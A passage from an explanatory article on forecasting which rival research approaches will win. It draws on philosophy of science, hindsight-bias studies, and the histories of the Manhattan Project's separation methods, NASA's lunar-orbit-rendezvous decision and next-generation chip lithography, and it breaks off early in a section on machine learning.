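# Predicting which rival research approaches will succeed in science and engineering

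## What makes research approaches rivals, and what counts as picking the winner?

Scientists and engineers often try several very different methods on the same problem, and funders and researchers must choose among them before anyone knows which will work. How well they can choose is a question for philosophers, historians and economists of science, and for forecasting researchers. It is also a practical question in AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, where many approaches compete and there is no agreed test of success.

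When Isaac Newton published his theory of gravitation in 1687, physicists already had René Descartes's explanation of the planets' orbits, in which fine matter fills all of space and carries the planets round the Sun in great whirlpools called vortices. Newton instead proposed that bodies attract each other instantly across immense distances. Some leading thinkers considered this a step backwards. Christiaan Huygens called the idea "absurd" and Gottfried Leibniz called it "occult", as the philosopher Imre Lakatos recounts in *The Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1978). Newton's theory nonetheless replaced Descartes's during the eighteenth century, and astronomers relied on it until Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity superseded it after 1915. In Einstein's theory, gravity no longer acts instantly at a distance.

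Huygens was badly wrong about what physicists would be using a hundred years later, but physicists now agree with him that bodies don't pull on each other instantly across empty space.

### Approaches and rivals

An approach is a way of attacking a problem, with its own methods and assumptions about what will work. It is close to what Lakatos called a research programme, whose members share a plan for what to work on next and a "hard core" of assumptions that they agree not to give up. When a prediction fails, they adjust the auxiliary hypotheses around the core instead.

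Rival approaches address the same problem and compete for people, money or adoption. Two laboratories that race each other with the same method are competitors, but they do not represent rival approaches.

Two approaches are radically different when learning that one has worked or failed barely changes your estimate that the other will work. In terms of probability, P(B given A) is close to P(B). Approaches that share a hidden assumption don't meet this test, because a flaw in the assumption would undermine them all. Rival explanations are not fully independent either, because proof of one would count against the other. Vortices and attraction, for example, cannot both be the true cause of planetary motion. But the difficulties of developing each explanation can still be independent. Trouble with the mechanics of vortices was not evidence about whether Newton's attraction would fit the motion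 of the Moon.

### Four meanings of winning

The simplest way for an approach to win is to reach the goal first. Followers of Copernicus predicted that Venus would show phases like the Moon's. Tycho Brahe's followers, who held that the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth, fitted the phases into their model afterwards. Lakatos credits the Copernicans, and treats predicting a result first as evidence about a programme as well as a matter of pride.

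An approach can also win by proving best in the long run, regardless of which one led at first. In the 1810s the English physician William Prout proposed, in effect, that the atomic weights of pure elements are whole numbers. Measurements contradicted this, putting chlorine's atomic weight near 35.5. The core of the idea was vindicated only a century later, when researchers found that ordinary chlorine is a mixture of isotopes, each with a weight close to a whole number. But the long run has no obvious end point, and the winner can depend on the date chosen. Newton's theory had beaten Descartes's by 1800 but had lost to Einstein's by 1920.

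Wide adoption is a third kind of victory, and it does not always follow merit. Lakatos's example is Mendelian genetics, which disappeared in Soviet Russia in the 1950s for reasons no theory of scientific rationality can explain. In an essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), Paul Feyerabend gives more ordinary reasons an approach can disappear, such as the young not bothering to follow their elders or an influential figure dying without leaving a strong school.

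Finally, a single answer may combine the rival approaches. Feyerabend describes three mutually incompatible outlooks in nineteenth-century physics: one based on mechanics, one on a theory of heat that did without mechanics, and one on the electrodynamics of Michael Faraday and James Clerk Maxwell. The work that led to the quantum of action, the first step towards quantum theory, drew on mechanics, thermodynamics and wave optics. Such outcomes support methodological pluralism, the view that a field should keep several approaches going rather than settle on one.

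"This approach will win" is therefore too loose a forecast to mark right or wrong until the forecaster has picked one of these meanings.

### Working on an idea without believing it

Forecasters can also leave unclear whether they are saying an approach is right or recommending work on it. Larry Laudan, an American philosopher of science, separated the two in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). He distinguished acceptance, which is believing that an idea is right, from pursuit, which is working on it because it may prove fruitful. Laudan had in mind a puzzle that Fischer (2026), in *Scientific Promise*, calls the problem of innovation. A new theory has almost always been tested less than its older rivals, so if scientists should accept only well-tested theories, how can it be rational to take up a new one? And if nobody takes it up, it can never gather the support it lacks.

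Deciding which theory to pursue requires different criteria from deciding which to accept, such as whether an idea has the resources to solve problems that its rivals leave unsolved. *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025) explains that if the criteria were the same and only the threshold were lower, the best-established theory would always come out on top and everyone would pursue it. Fischer, following the philosopher Eli Lichtenstein, points out that Copernicus had no finished Sun-centred system to accept. Copernicus judged that further repairs were unlikely to make Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy both simpler and more accurate, and that a fresh start might do better.

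It can be sensible, then, to pursue an idea that you think is probably false. Suppose an established approach has a 60 per cent chance of a result worth 10 units, and a long shot has a 10 per cent chance of a result worth 100. The expected values are 6 and 10, so the long shot is the better bet even though it will most likely fail. Scientists sometimes pursue a theory in order to refute it. Newton worked out the vortex theory in detail to show that it contradicted Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Belief is often barely relevant. Duerr and Fischer's *Rationally warranted promise* (2025) quotes Laudan's remark that many theories deal with ideal cases, which scientists neither believe nor reject.

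Laudan also proposed that scientists pursue the tradition with the highest rate of progress, meaning the one whose theories are improving fastest at solving problems. Von Eckardt (1990) criticised this rule in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, with the dispute over cognitive science in mind. An obvious worry is that a new approach has hardly any record from which to compute a rate, and that the rate depends on how many people have been working on it. In a passage that Fischer quotes, Feyerabend says that demanding a guarantee before pursuing an idea is "putting the cart before the horse", since only the research can supply the guarantee. Fischer replies that scientists can have reasons that fall short of a guarantee, but he also stresses that an idea fulfils its promise only if somebody puts in the effort. Predicting whether an approach will succeed therefore partly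 means predicting who will work on it.

### How long should a field wait?

Lakatos proposed a way to judge rival research programmes while work on them continues. A programme is progressing as long as its theorists predict new facts, with some success, before experimenters find them. It is degenerating when its theorists only explain facts afterwards, whether those facts were discovered by chance or predicted by a rival programme. By this measure, Descartes's followers were losing to the Newtonians, because they explained everything the Newtonians predicted, but always afterwards.

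Lakatos denied that anyone can use the score to pick a winner immediately. No single contradiction or failed prediction defeats a programme, and one that lags far behind may still recover. Scientists call an experiment "crucial" only long afterwards, when one programme has beaten the other. Feyerabend adds some reasons for patience. Experimenters make different errors and need time to reconcile them. When Dayton Miller repeated the Michelson–Morley experiment, a test for the Earth's motion through the ether, and got a discordant result, physicists took about twenty-five years to account for it satisfactorily. A new theory may also depend on sciences that are not yet advanced enough. To test Copernicus's theory with a telescope, astronomers needed to know how telescopes and eyes work together, and they needed a physics of moving bodies.

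Feyerabend then turned this patience against Lakatos, arguing that what looks like degeneration may be the start of a much longer advance, so the scores can guide decisions only if they come with a time limit. But once you set a limit, someone can ask why you shouldn't wait a little longer, and Lakatos had himself used that argument against philosophers who would drop a theory at its first refutation. Without a limit, the standard forbids nothing, and Feyerabend called it a "verbal ornament".

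Lakatos answered that Feyerabend had confused appraisal with advice. The score measures how well a programme is doing, but a low score does not oblige anyone to quit. A scientist may stay with a programme even after a rival has overtaken it, as long as they do not deny its poor public record. Lakatos wrote that "it is perfectly rational to play a risky game" but irrational to deceive oneself about the risk. For the same reason, he wanted the rivals' scores to be public at all times.

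This seems a fair answer for an individual scientist with time to spare, but it works less well for anyone with a budget. In the same note, Lakatos recommends that journal editors refuse such holdouts' papers and that research foundations refuse them money. That is advice, and it brings back the time limit, because a funder has to decide when to start refusing.

An episode from Lakatos's own circle suggests how such advice could go wrong. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active help, judged that the programme explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating, at least compared with the rival programme that explained them by heredity. Thirteen years later James Flynn documented massive IQ gains between generations of the same populations, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme took the lead. A foundation that had acted on the 1974 judgment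 would have stopped funding the side that later moved ahead. Alan Musgrave and Charles Pigden tell the story in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* and find it "at least a bit embarrassing". They found no developed answer to Feyerabend in Lakatos's surviving letters, and they regard the problem as open.

The most likely solution is to set the deadline by something other than the score, such as the size of the budget or the date when somebody needs an answer.

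### Looking back with the answer in hand

If verdicts come late, people form most of their beliefs about choosing well in hindsight, when they already know who won. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect of that knowledge in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). Fischhoff gave students in Israel a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, along with four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a sentence stating that one of the outcomes had happened, a different one for each group, so three of the four groups read something false. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, going by the account. Each group in the version below had 20 students.

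| Outcome | Average estimate with no outcome given | Average estimate from the group that read it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true outcome) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across all the events, and the estimate rose in every one, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Reading an outcome also changed how relevant students found particular facts. The fact that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses scored 4.28 on a seven-point relevance scale among students who knew no outcome, and 5.78 among those who read that the British had won.

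Some of this could be learning, as Fischhoff acknowledged, since an outcome is information about the forces at work. The results of his follow-up experiments are harder to explain that way. He asked new students to answer as if they did not know what had happened, and the average rise was still 9.2 points. It was 8.7 points when he asked others to guess the answers of students who really did not know.

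The replication atlas kept by FORRT, an organisation that promotes open research practices, lists one successful and two failed attempts to repeat *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. In the successful one, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tried the same experiment on 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of only 0.12. Pinto (2024) reports the other failure in almost the same words, so the two may rest on one set of data. In a related study closer to the judging of research, Paul Slovic and Fischhoff tested in 1977 how surprising people find experimental results. Chen and colleagues repeated that study as well, with 608 people and an effect of 0.40, according to FORRT's entry *On the psychology of experimental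 surprises*. Psychologists have found hindsight bias in many other settings, from medical diagnoses to labour disputes, so the bias itself seems well established, but its size in any one setting is uncertain.

In the history of research, hindsight can make the early signs of a winning approach seem obvious and its doubters seem foolish. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) warns that people who find nothing surprising in the past may face many surprises in the future.

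Famous stories of vindicated outsiders are also misleading because they were chosen after the outsider turned out to be right, and careful reading can't correct for that. Fischhoff quotes the historian R. H. Tawney's complaint that historians give prominence to the forces that triumphed and push the others into the background. Newton's work on gravitation while eminent men scoffed became a lesson in persistence, but nobody draws that lesson from the years he spent, about as persistently, on alchemy. If experts dismissed a thousand dissenters and ten were right, a book about those ten would show the experts wrong every time, even though they were right in 99% of cases. Finding out whether ridicule or stubbornness predicts anything would require a full list of dissenters, drawn up before the results came in.

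The stories also tend to give the outsider too much credit. Prout believed that careful use of the techniques of his day would eliminate the atomic weights that did not fit his hypothesis, but it did not. He also did not set out the research programme that was later named after him. Lakatos, who admired that programme, says it "is not Prout's programme".

### Four questions for any contest

These difficulties suggest what to ask of a contest before drawing a lesson from it.

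1. Who said what, and when? The useful evidence is an advance judgement: a dated, recorded statement about which approach will succeed, made before the decisive result. It is worth more if the speaker makes clear which kind of winning is at stake, and whether the point is to believe in the approach or to work on it. Scored forecasts, in which people attach probabilities to future results and somebody later marks them, are the cleanest case.

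2. How did the field divide its effort? Lakatos thought that the team with more creative talent would usually win, and that a brilliant school with rich backers might push almost any programme ahead. If that is even half true, some victories mainly show where the talent and money went, and an approach that nobody funded has not lost a fair test.

3. What settled the matter? It may have been a test that both sides accepted, but it may also have been cost, a funder's decision, a merger, or the retirement of the people on one side.

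4. How long before that could a good judge have known? The judge has to work from the evidence available on the day, without the ending. Copernicus published in 1543, and Galileo observed the phases of Venus in 1610. Those phases ruled out Ptolemy's arrangement and left Tycho's standing. An astronomer in 1600 had arguments about simplicity to go on, and no telescope. The length of the warning matters as much as its accuracy, since a funder who learns the winner a year before everyone else has already spent most of the money.

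## Did engineers know in advance which approach would work?

Three engineering contests left good records of which approaches people expected to work: the American atomic bomb project of the Second World War, NASA's choice of a flight plan for the Moon in 1961 and 1962, and the chip industry's search in the 1990s for a new way to print circuits.

The written record matters because even the central figures forget. In 1965 the journalist Stephane Groueff asked James Conant, the chemist who had overseen the bomb project's science, about the 1942 decision to back every leading route at once. "I don't remember anything about it, frankly," Conant said in *Interview with Dr. James Conant*. He added that a committee had made the recommendation and that he had not voted. Hershberg's *Conant & the Bomb* quotes Conant's wartime letters and describes the decision as effectively Conant's to make.

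### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project's leaders needed a material that could sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and they had two candidates. One was a rare form of uranium, which they would have to separate from ordinary uranium. The other was plutonium, a newly discovered element that they hoped to make in a reactor. Physicists had proposed several ways to separate uranium, but none was proven on an industrial scale, and opinion about the best one kept changing. The judgements below come from the Department of Energy's official history, *Manhattan Project* (2010), and the economist F. M. Scherer's *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011).

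| Date | Who was judging | What they favoured |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | Many of the scientists | The centrifuge, which got much of the early money for separation |
| July 1941 | Britain's MAUD committee | Gaseous diffusion; the committee dismissed plutonium and every other separation process |
| December 1941 | The American project | Gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge |
| March 1942 | Vannevar Bush, head of wartime research | The electromagnetic process, as a possible short cut |
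| May 1942 | The committee of programme heads | No favourite among four routes |
| November 1942 | The project's governing committees | The electromagnetic process and the plutonium reactor, ahead of gaseous diffusion; they cancelled the centrifuge |
| Early December 1942 | A review panel under the chemical engineer Warren Lewis | Gaseous diffusion, with doubts about the electromagnetic process |

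The centrifuge went from favourite to cancelled in about two years, and gaseous diffusion went from first place to third and back again in less than one. The rankings changed because Ernest Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley produced enriched samples sooner than expected, the gaseous diffusion team could not make a crucial component, and parts of the model centrifuge kept breaking. The scientists knew their estimates were rough. When General Leslie Groves, who took command in September 1942, asked how accurately they could estimate the amount of material needed for a bomb, they said to within a factor of ten. Groves compared himself to a caterer who has to be ready for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests. His complaint appears in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011), a study of the project as a series of management decisions.

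The leaders also misjudged how soon they would be able to choose. On 20 February 1942, Conant recommended pursuing all five approaches (he now counted two kinds of reactor separately) until 1 July, when he hoped a front runner would begin to emerge. In his 9 March letter to Roosevelt (1942), Bush expected to be able to select the best methods by the next summer. When the committee met on 23 May, it could not find a front runner.

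Conant had already explained to Bush why he did not want to force the choice. He wrote that spring that all the methods looked equally promising, but that unforeseen delays could easily make one of them six months or a year slower than another. Anyone who discarded two or three of them might therefore be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". Lenfle dates the letter to 14 May 1942 in one place and to 14 April in another. May seems more likely, because Bush asked Conant that month to gather the programme heads and recommend what to build.

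Conant thought that the methods probably differed a lot in quality but that nobody could yet tell which were better. His other reasons had little to do with the methods' merits. He feared that Germany might be as much as a year ahead and that a delay of three months could be fatal. He also admitted to Bush that if he disappointed some of the scientists, they might take their complaints to the public or to the country's leading physicists.

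Pursuing several approaches at once was easier because research was cheap compared with construction. The Department of Energy's *Office of Scientific Research and Development* gives Conant's estimate that the research office could keep all five approaches going at full speed until the end of 1942 and still finish its programme for between $10 million and $17 million. The office eventually spent $14.6 million on the bomb, against $2.2 billion under the Army, so the stage when the leaders kept most of their options open cost less than 1 per cent of the total. The economist Richard Nelson later used the project as his main example in analysing when parallel development is worthwhile.

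#### Dropping routes, and nearly dropping the wrong one

In October 1942 Conant called the centrifuge the "weakest horse", and the committees cancelled it the next month, although its supporters tried repeatedly to revive it. This judgement was probably right for the war, because Westinghouse could not get a model to run reliably. It was a poor guide to the longer run, because the centrifuge later became, as Scherer notes, the preferred method of poorer countries.

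The Lewis panel came closer to a serious mistake. Lewis and three men from the chemical company DuPont toured the laboratories in late November and concluded that gaseous diffusion had "the best overall chance of success". Lawrence showed them his equipment running, but they still doubted that the electromagnetic process would work at full scale and recommended more development at Berkeley. Conant objected that a gaseous diffusion plant would have to be complete before it yielded enough uranium for even one weapon, while an electromagnetic plant could start producing as soon as its first units were installed. He won a compromise that kept work on the electromagnetic process going. The electromagnetic plant began operating in November 1943 and was the only one to produce fully enriched uranium until the end of 1946, according to *Y-12 electromagnetic separation process wins approval*, a history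 written at the plant's site by the Y-12 National Security Complex.

Lawrence's own forecast was also poor. He said his machines could produce enough uranium for a bomb by July 1944, but they took about a year longer. Conant seems to have judged best, by asking which process would give useful output, and therefore useful information, while the others were still under construction. He did not predict which process would prove superior.

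Conant also misjudged plutonium. He doubted its prospects and suspected that its backers were as interested in nuclear power as in a weapon. When Arthur Compton, who led the work, told him it was a time for faith, Conant replied, "It isn't faith we need now, Arthur. It's works." He still let the programme continue. Groves told DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium plant on 1 December 1942, one day before the first reactor achieved a chain reaction.

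#### The crisis of 1944

By the spring of 1944 the uranium plants were badly behind schedule. Los Alamos had two main bomb designs. Its scientists considered the "gun" design much more reliable and put most of their effort into a plutonium version of it, while a small group worked on the second design, implosion, as a backup. In April the first plutonium from a reactor arrived, and it behaved differently from the tiny samples the scientists had relied on. By July they were sure that the gun design would never work with plutonium. According to Lenfle, the project then lacked the uranium for a gun bomb and had no working design for a plutonium one.

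Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, was able to move most of its people to the backup within two weeks because he and Groves had decided at the outset not to rely on one design. Even then he did not treat the failure as certain. On 18 July he told Groves that they should wind down the plutonium gun work so that they could resume it at any time in the following month without losing more than a month.

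The uranium plants got help from outside the project. Thermal diffusion, a separation process that Philip Abelson was developing for the Navy, had failed three reviews. The Department of Energy's *The Navy and Thermal Diffusion* records that a government committee evaluated it in 1940, that Bush and Conant decided in 1942 that it would take too long, and that reviewers in early 1943 advised against using it in place of gaseous diffusion. Abelson kept working on it. President Roosevelt had kept the Navy out of the bomb project, and Groves was not up to date with its work when Oppenheimer wrote to him in late April 1944 to suggest that Abelson's slightly enriched product could feed the other plants. Groves gave a contractor ninety days to build a plant with more than twenty times as many separation columns as Abelson's.

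The reviewers were right about thermal diffusion as a rival to the other processes, since it never replaced any of them, but they had not considered that it might be useful alongside them. By the spring of 1945 the project was running three formerly competing methods in sequence.

Lenfle considers this the main lesson of the case. The Manhattan Project's managers moved people between approaches, added one that they had earlier rejected, and combined several. This differs from a parallel strategy, in which managers develop several approaches at once and later pick the best, though economists had used the project as the classic example of one since the 1950s. The managers could combine the separation processes because they all produced enriched uranium, at different concentrations, so one plant could use another's output. Uranium and plutonium could not be combined like this, and the project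 pursued both to the end. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima and a plutonium bomb of the backup design on Nagasaki.

#### How good were the forecasts?

Forecasts of the date were easier to check than forecasts of the method, and most were too optimistic. The scientists who met in May 1942 predicted six bombs by July 1944, and possibly by January 1944. The first test took place in July 1945, and Conant said in 1965 that the July 1944 forecast "was wrong by a year." In May 1941, a National Academy of Sciences committee had told Bush that a bomb would certainly not be ready before 1945. Bush found the report disappointing. It was right about the date, though the committee could hardly have foreseen a $2 billion programme.

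Forecasts improved once fewer basic questions remained. By the summer of 1944 the leaders were fairly confident of having a uranium bomb by 1 August 1945, according to the Department of Energy, and the Army used one on 6 August. They were much less sure of the implosion design. Groves reluctantly agreed to a costly full test, and nobody knew that the design worked until that test, three weeks before Hiroshima. A good judge might have known a year ahead that the uranium bomb would work, but would have had almost no advance notice about implosion.

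Lenfle argues that wartime conditions do not limit the lessons, because almost unlimited resources only gave managers the freedom to try more strategies. This is a reasonable defence of studying the project but a weaker reason to imitate it, because economists chose the case for its success and nobody ran a second project that backed only one route for comparison. The record does show that in 1942 the best-informed people in the country could not have picked which single route to back with any confidence.

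### Three ways to the Moon

On 25 May 1961 President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit the United States to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. NASA did not yet know how it would get there. Its engineers were considering three main flight plans:

- Direct ascent: an enormous rocket, the Nova, would send one spacecraft to the Moon, and the whole spacecraft would land and come back.
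- Earth orbit rendezvous: several smaller rockets would carry up parts or fuel for the lunar spacecraft, and the crew would set off once they had joined or fuelled it in orbit around the Earth.
- Lunar orbit rendezvous: a single rocket would send a mother ship and a small lander to orbit the Moon. Two astronauts would go down in the lander, return to the mother ship and abandon the lander before flying home.

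The attraction of lunar orbit rendezvous was weight. A spacecraft needs fuel to slow down for landing and more fuel to take off again, and the amount depends on everything it carries. The rocket equation gives the ratio of the mass at the start to the mass at the end as

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} = e^{\Delta v / v_e}$$

where $\Delta v$ is the total change in speed and $v_e$ is the speed of the exhaust. Going down from lunar orbit to the surface and back takes about 4 kilometres per second, and a suitable engine has an exhaust speed of about 3. The ratio is therefore about 3.8, so each tonne that makes the round trip needs roughly 2.8 tonnes of fuel, before adding anything for larger tanks and engines. If the heat shield and the fuel for the journey home stay in orbit, the mission saves that fuel as well. The savings were enough to bring the mission within reach of one Saturn V rocket.

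The objection was that in 1961 no one had ever brought two spacecraft together in orbit, and two astronauts would die if the rendezvous failed near the Moon. After a failure near the Earth, the crew could still come home.

John Houbolt, an engineer at NASA's Langley Research Center, argued that the rendezvous was manageable and that the weight savings were decisive. When he presented the idea to senior colleagues in December 1960, the spacecraft designer Maxime Faget reportedly protested that Houbolt's figures were false. Study groups in the summer of 1961 leaned towards Earth orbit rendezvous, which Wernher von Braun's rocket centre in Alabama also preferred. In November Houbolt bypassed his superiors and sent a nine-page letter to Robert Seamans, NASA's associate administrator. He said he was writing "somewhat as a voice in the wilderness" and asked, "Do we want to go to the moon or not?"

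Faget was right to question the figures, because Houbolt's early estimates of the lander's weight were too low. The lander that landed in 1969 weighed about 15 tonnes with its fuel. The plan was still viable because its advantage was large enough to make up for the error.

#### What settled the choice

Joseph Shea, a systems engineer at NASA headquarters, organised a detailed comparison of the plans in the first half of 1962. His staff and the NASA centres answered the same questions about each plan, including its weight, cost, schedule, reliability and likely development problems. By then the centre responsible for the spacecraft, which was moving to Houston, had come to favour lunar orbit rendezvous. Its engineers had found it very hard to design one vehicle that could land on the Moon and survive re-entry into the Earth's atmosphere, and with a separate lander no vehicle had to do both.

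On 7 June von Braun surprised many of his own staff by recommending lunar orbit rendezvous. He said that all the plans under study were feasible with enough time and money, but that this one offered the best chance of landing within the decade. He also warned that NASA was losing time by not deciding. NASA announced on 11 July that it had chosen lunar orbit rendezvous. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, still opposed the choice and argued with NASA's leaders about it in front of the president that September, but NASA confirmed the decision in November.

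Other factors besides the comparison influenced the decision. NASA had already committed to the Saturn V, which counted against any plan that needed a larger rocket. Von Braun's recommendation also included an unmanned cargo craft, which could have given his centre more work. It is difficult to say how much of the agreement came from engineering and how much from bargaining. Still, both centres that changed sides gave technical reasons that outsiders could check, and von Braun's centre gave up a plan that would have needed more of its rockets.

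#### Was it the best plan?

NASA used analysis to choose a plan before anyone had built a lander, and the plan worked. Astronauts first brought two spacecraft together in orbit in December 1965, more than three years after the decision. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in July 1969, five months before the end of the decade, and five more crews landed after it.

This shows that lunar orbit rendezvous was good enough for NASA's needs, but not that the alternatives were worse. Nobody flew them, and von Braun thought they could work. An Earth orbit mission might have been late, or it might also have landed in 1969 and provided useful experience of assembling things in space. The lander had at least one advantage that played little part in the decision. The crew of Apollo 13 used theirs as a lifeboat in 1970 after an explosion crippled the mother ship. If the first attempt had ended in disaster behind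 the Moon, Wiesner would have looked prescient, even though the evidence available in 1962 would have been the same.

The Soviet Union also chose lunar orbit rendezvous for its crewed landing programme. This gives some support to the analysis, although Soviet planners knew what the Americans had chosen. The choice of flight plan was not enough to land a crew, because the Soviet Moon rocket failed on all four of its test flights.

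Houbolt's opponents changed their minds after doing the calculations themselves, and this took them about eighteen months. That is more useful evidence than the story often told about Houbolt, in which a lone engineer was right when the experts were wrong. He deserves the credit, but people tell that story because he won.

### The chip industry takes a vote

Chipmakers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer, a process called optical lithography. In the 1990s they expected the process to reach its limits soon, because long wavelengths of light cannot easily print very small patterns. Sematech, a research consortium of chip companies, brought the field together to discuss what should come next.

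Researchers from all the major companies met in Colorado Springs in November 1997. They had five leading options for lithography (Semiconductor Digest, *Sematech litho meeting*, 1998). IBM and Mitsubishi supported X-rays, Siemens supported ion beams, and Intel supported extreme ultraviolet light, which has a much shorter wavelength than the light then in use. Lucent promoted SCALPEL, a system that projects electrons through a mask. The fifth option was to write patterns directly with many electron beams. X-ray lithography was the most developed, but SCALPEL reportedly came first in a straw poll at the end of the meeting.

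Some participants had hoped to cut the list to two or three, but they could not, and the difficulties seem to have humbled them. The magazine's reporters wrote that most could explain why somebody else's method had lost, but also seemed to be backing away from their own organisations' choices. The existing process cost under $25 for each layer of a chip, while estimates for the new ones ran from $50 to more than $160.

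The order changed thirteen months later, in December 1998, when about 110 representatives voted extreme ultraviolet the technology "most likely to succeed" in commercial production, with SCALPEL second. The vote appears in an encyclopedia debate from the early 2000s, Knight and Nagel's *As the "next-generation" lithography (NGL) system, is extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUVL) more promising*.

The following June, *Cost analysis on the next-generation lithography technology* (Gomei, 1999) gave a third answer. It compared X-rays, ion beams, extreme ultraviolet and SCALPEL on the cost of equipment, masks and processing, and on how fast each could process wafers. X-rays appeared cheapest if several printing machines shared one X-ray source. Gomei thought that extreme ultraviolet would have to process wafers faster to compete, because its machines and masks would be expensive, and that SCALPEL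 might never be fast enough.

At another of the Colorado Springs workshops around this time, participants stopped looking for a single winner and favoured different methods for different sizes of printed feature, Electronic Design reported. They preferred optical methods at 130 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), a mixture of optical, electron projection and extreme ultraviolet at 70, and only electron projection and extreme ultraviolet at 50 and 35. In the autumn of 2000, a further workshop recommended that the industry commercialise just those two. "Today, lithographers from around the world agree," said Sematech's director of lithography in Semiconductor Digest's *Lithographers narrow NGL options* (2000).

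#### What happened next

In 2001, supporters of extreme ultraviolet lithography claimed that it could print 70-nanometre features by 2005. The head of one equipment company told a magazine that there was "no question in my mind" that it was the right solution. Knight and Nagel's contributors disagreed about extreme ultraviolet, but both sides accepted that optical lithography was near its end. One contributor called optical lithography "outmoded" and gave its limit as 130 nanometres.

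Optical lithography lasted much longer than that. The smallest feature that a lens can print is roughly

$$k \times \frac{\text{wavelength}}{\text{numerical aperture}}$$

where $k$ depends on the process and the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. In air the aperture cannot exceed 1. Around 2002 Burn Lin, an engineer at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, pressed the industry to put water between the lens and the wafer, an old idea from microscopy. Water shortens the wavelength of light by a factor of about 1.44, so existing 193-nanometre light would behave as if it had a wavelength of 134 nanometres. That was better than the 157-nanometre light on which companies were spending heavily, and it let them keep most of their existing lasers and masks. Intel dropped the 157-nanometre system from its plans in 2003. By 2008 chipmakers were using the water-based method,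 known as immersion lithography, in volume production. They later stretched it further by printing a single layer in several passes.

Extreme ultraviolet lithography reached production about two decades after the 1998 vote. Samsung announced in October 2018 that it had begun production with it, and TSMC announced high-volume production in October 2019. X-ray, ion beam and electron projection lithography never became standard production methods.

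The voters in 1998 were therefore right about which of the new methods would succeed but badly wrong about when. Chip companies in 1998 most needed to know how to print the chips of 2005 or 2008, and the answer turned out to be an improved version of the technology that the new methods were meant to replace. This improved version was missing from the 1997 list because the voters assumed the older technology would decline.

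Gomei's study predicted the wrong winner, but it correctly identified the light source's lack of power as the obstacle that would delay the successful approach. In 2001 the programme director of Intel's consortium estimated that the light source needed to be ten times more powerful to print 80 wafers an hour, and machines reached that rate only in the mid-2010s. Mask defects were another problem. The laboratories had reduced them to below 0.1 per square centimetre, but the target was 0.001. Ron Adner and Rahul Kapoor, who study how new technologies displace old ones, attribute much of the delay to surrounding components such as the light source and masks.

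The vote may also have been self-fulfilling. Peter Silverman of Intel said in 2001 that the industry did not have the resources to develop both finalists. Because most of the money went to extreme ultraviolet, nobody found out what electron projection could do with twenty years of development. The speed problem that Gomei saw in SCALPEL suggests that it would have struggled anyway.

### What made judgement easier or harder

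NASA's engineers could calculate most of the differences between the plans. The equations were decades old, and even a large error in the lander's weight did not reverse the ranking. The bomb project's scientists were in a much worse position because they were working with materials that barely existed. The lithographers were somewhere in between. Their calculations of how fine a pattern each method might print were broadly right, but they could not calculate how many years it would take to build a bright enough light source, which determined when extreme ultraviolet would be useful.

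NASA's goal was also fixed, since a flight plan only had to land people on the Moon by the end of 1969. A new printing method, by contrast, had to beat whatever optical engineers had achieved by the time it was ready, and every delay gave them longer to improve. Predicting whether a new method would succeed therefore also required forecasting how much optical printing would improve, and few of the experts who gathered to discuss successors to optical printing had much reason to do that carefully.

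In all three contests, most of the judges had something to gain from the answer. Lawrence promoted his own machines, and the companies that sponsored lithography methods sent people to vote on them. For an outsider, the more informative judgements came from people who made a concession, as von Braun did when he gave up Earth orbit rendezvous.

The bomb project and the chip industry also benefited considerably from work their selection committees had not chosen. Thermal diffusion survived because the Navy paid for it after the bomb project's reviewers had turned it down three times. Optical lithography kept improving because chipmakers still had products to ship while they waited for its replacement.

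## Did experts foresee when learned methods would overtake hand-built ones?

The lithographers who voted in 1998 picked the right successor to optical printing but expected it more than ten years too soon. Experts have often made the opposite mistake about machine learning. In protein science and weather forecasting, learned methods overtook the established ones earlier than many specialists thought likely.

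Hand-built methods encode expert knowledge as rules, measurements or equations. A hand-built program for recognising cats might look for edges and textures that its designers chose, and a hand-built weather model solves equations for the motion of air. Learned methods extract patterns from data. Their designers usually start with a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers, and a training procedure changes the numbers until the network's outputs match known examples. The two overlap, since engineers tune hand-built models to data and build some of their knowledge into learned ones.

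### Image recognition

Neural networks were out of favour for most of their history. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated the perceptron, a simple network that learned to tell patterns apart. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected it to lead to a computer able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert challenged such hopes in *Perceptrons* (1969), proving that a simple network cannot tell whether a figure is all in one piece if each unit receives input from only part of the picture. Their proofs did not cover networks with several layers, but their "intuitive judgment" was that extending the work to these would be "sterile".

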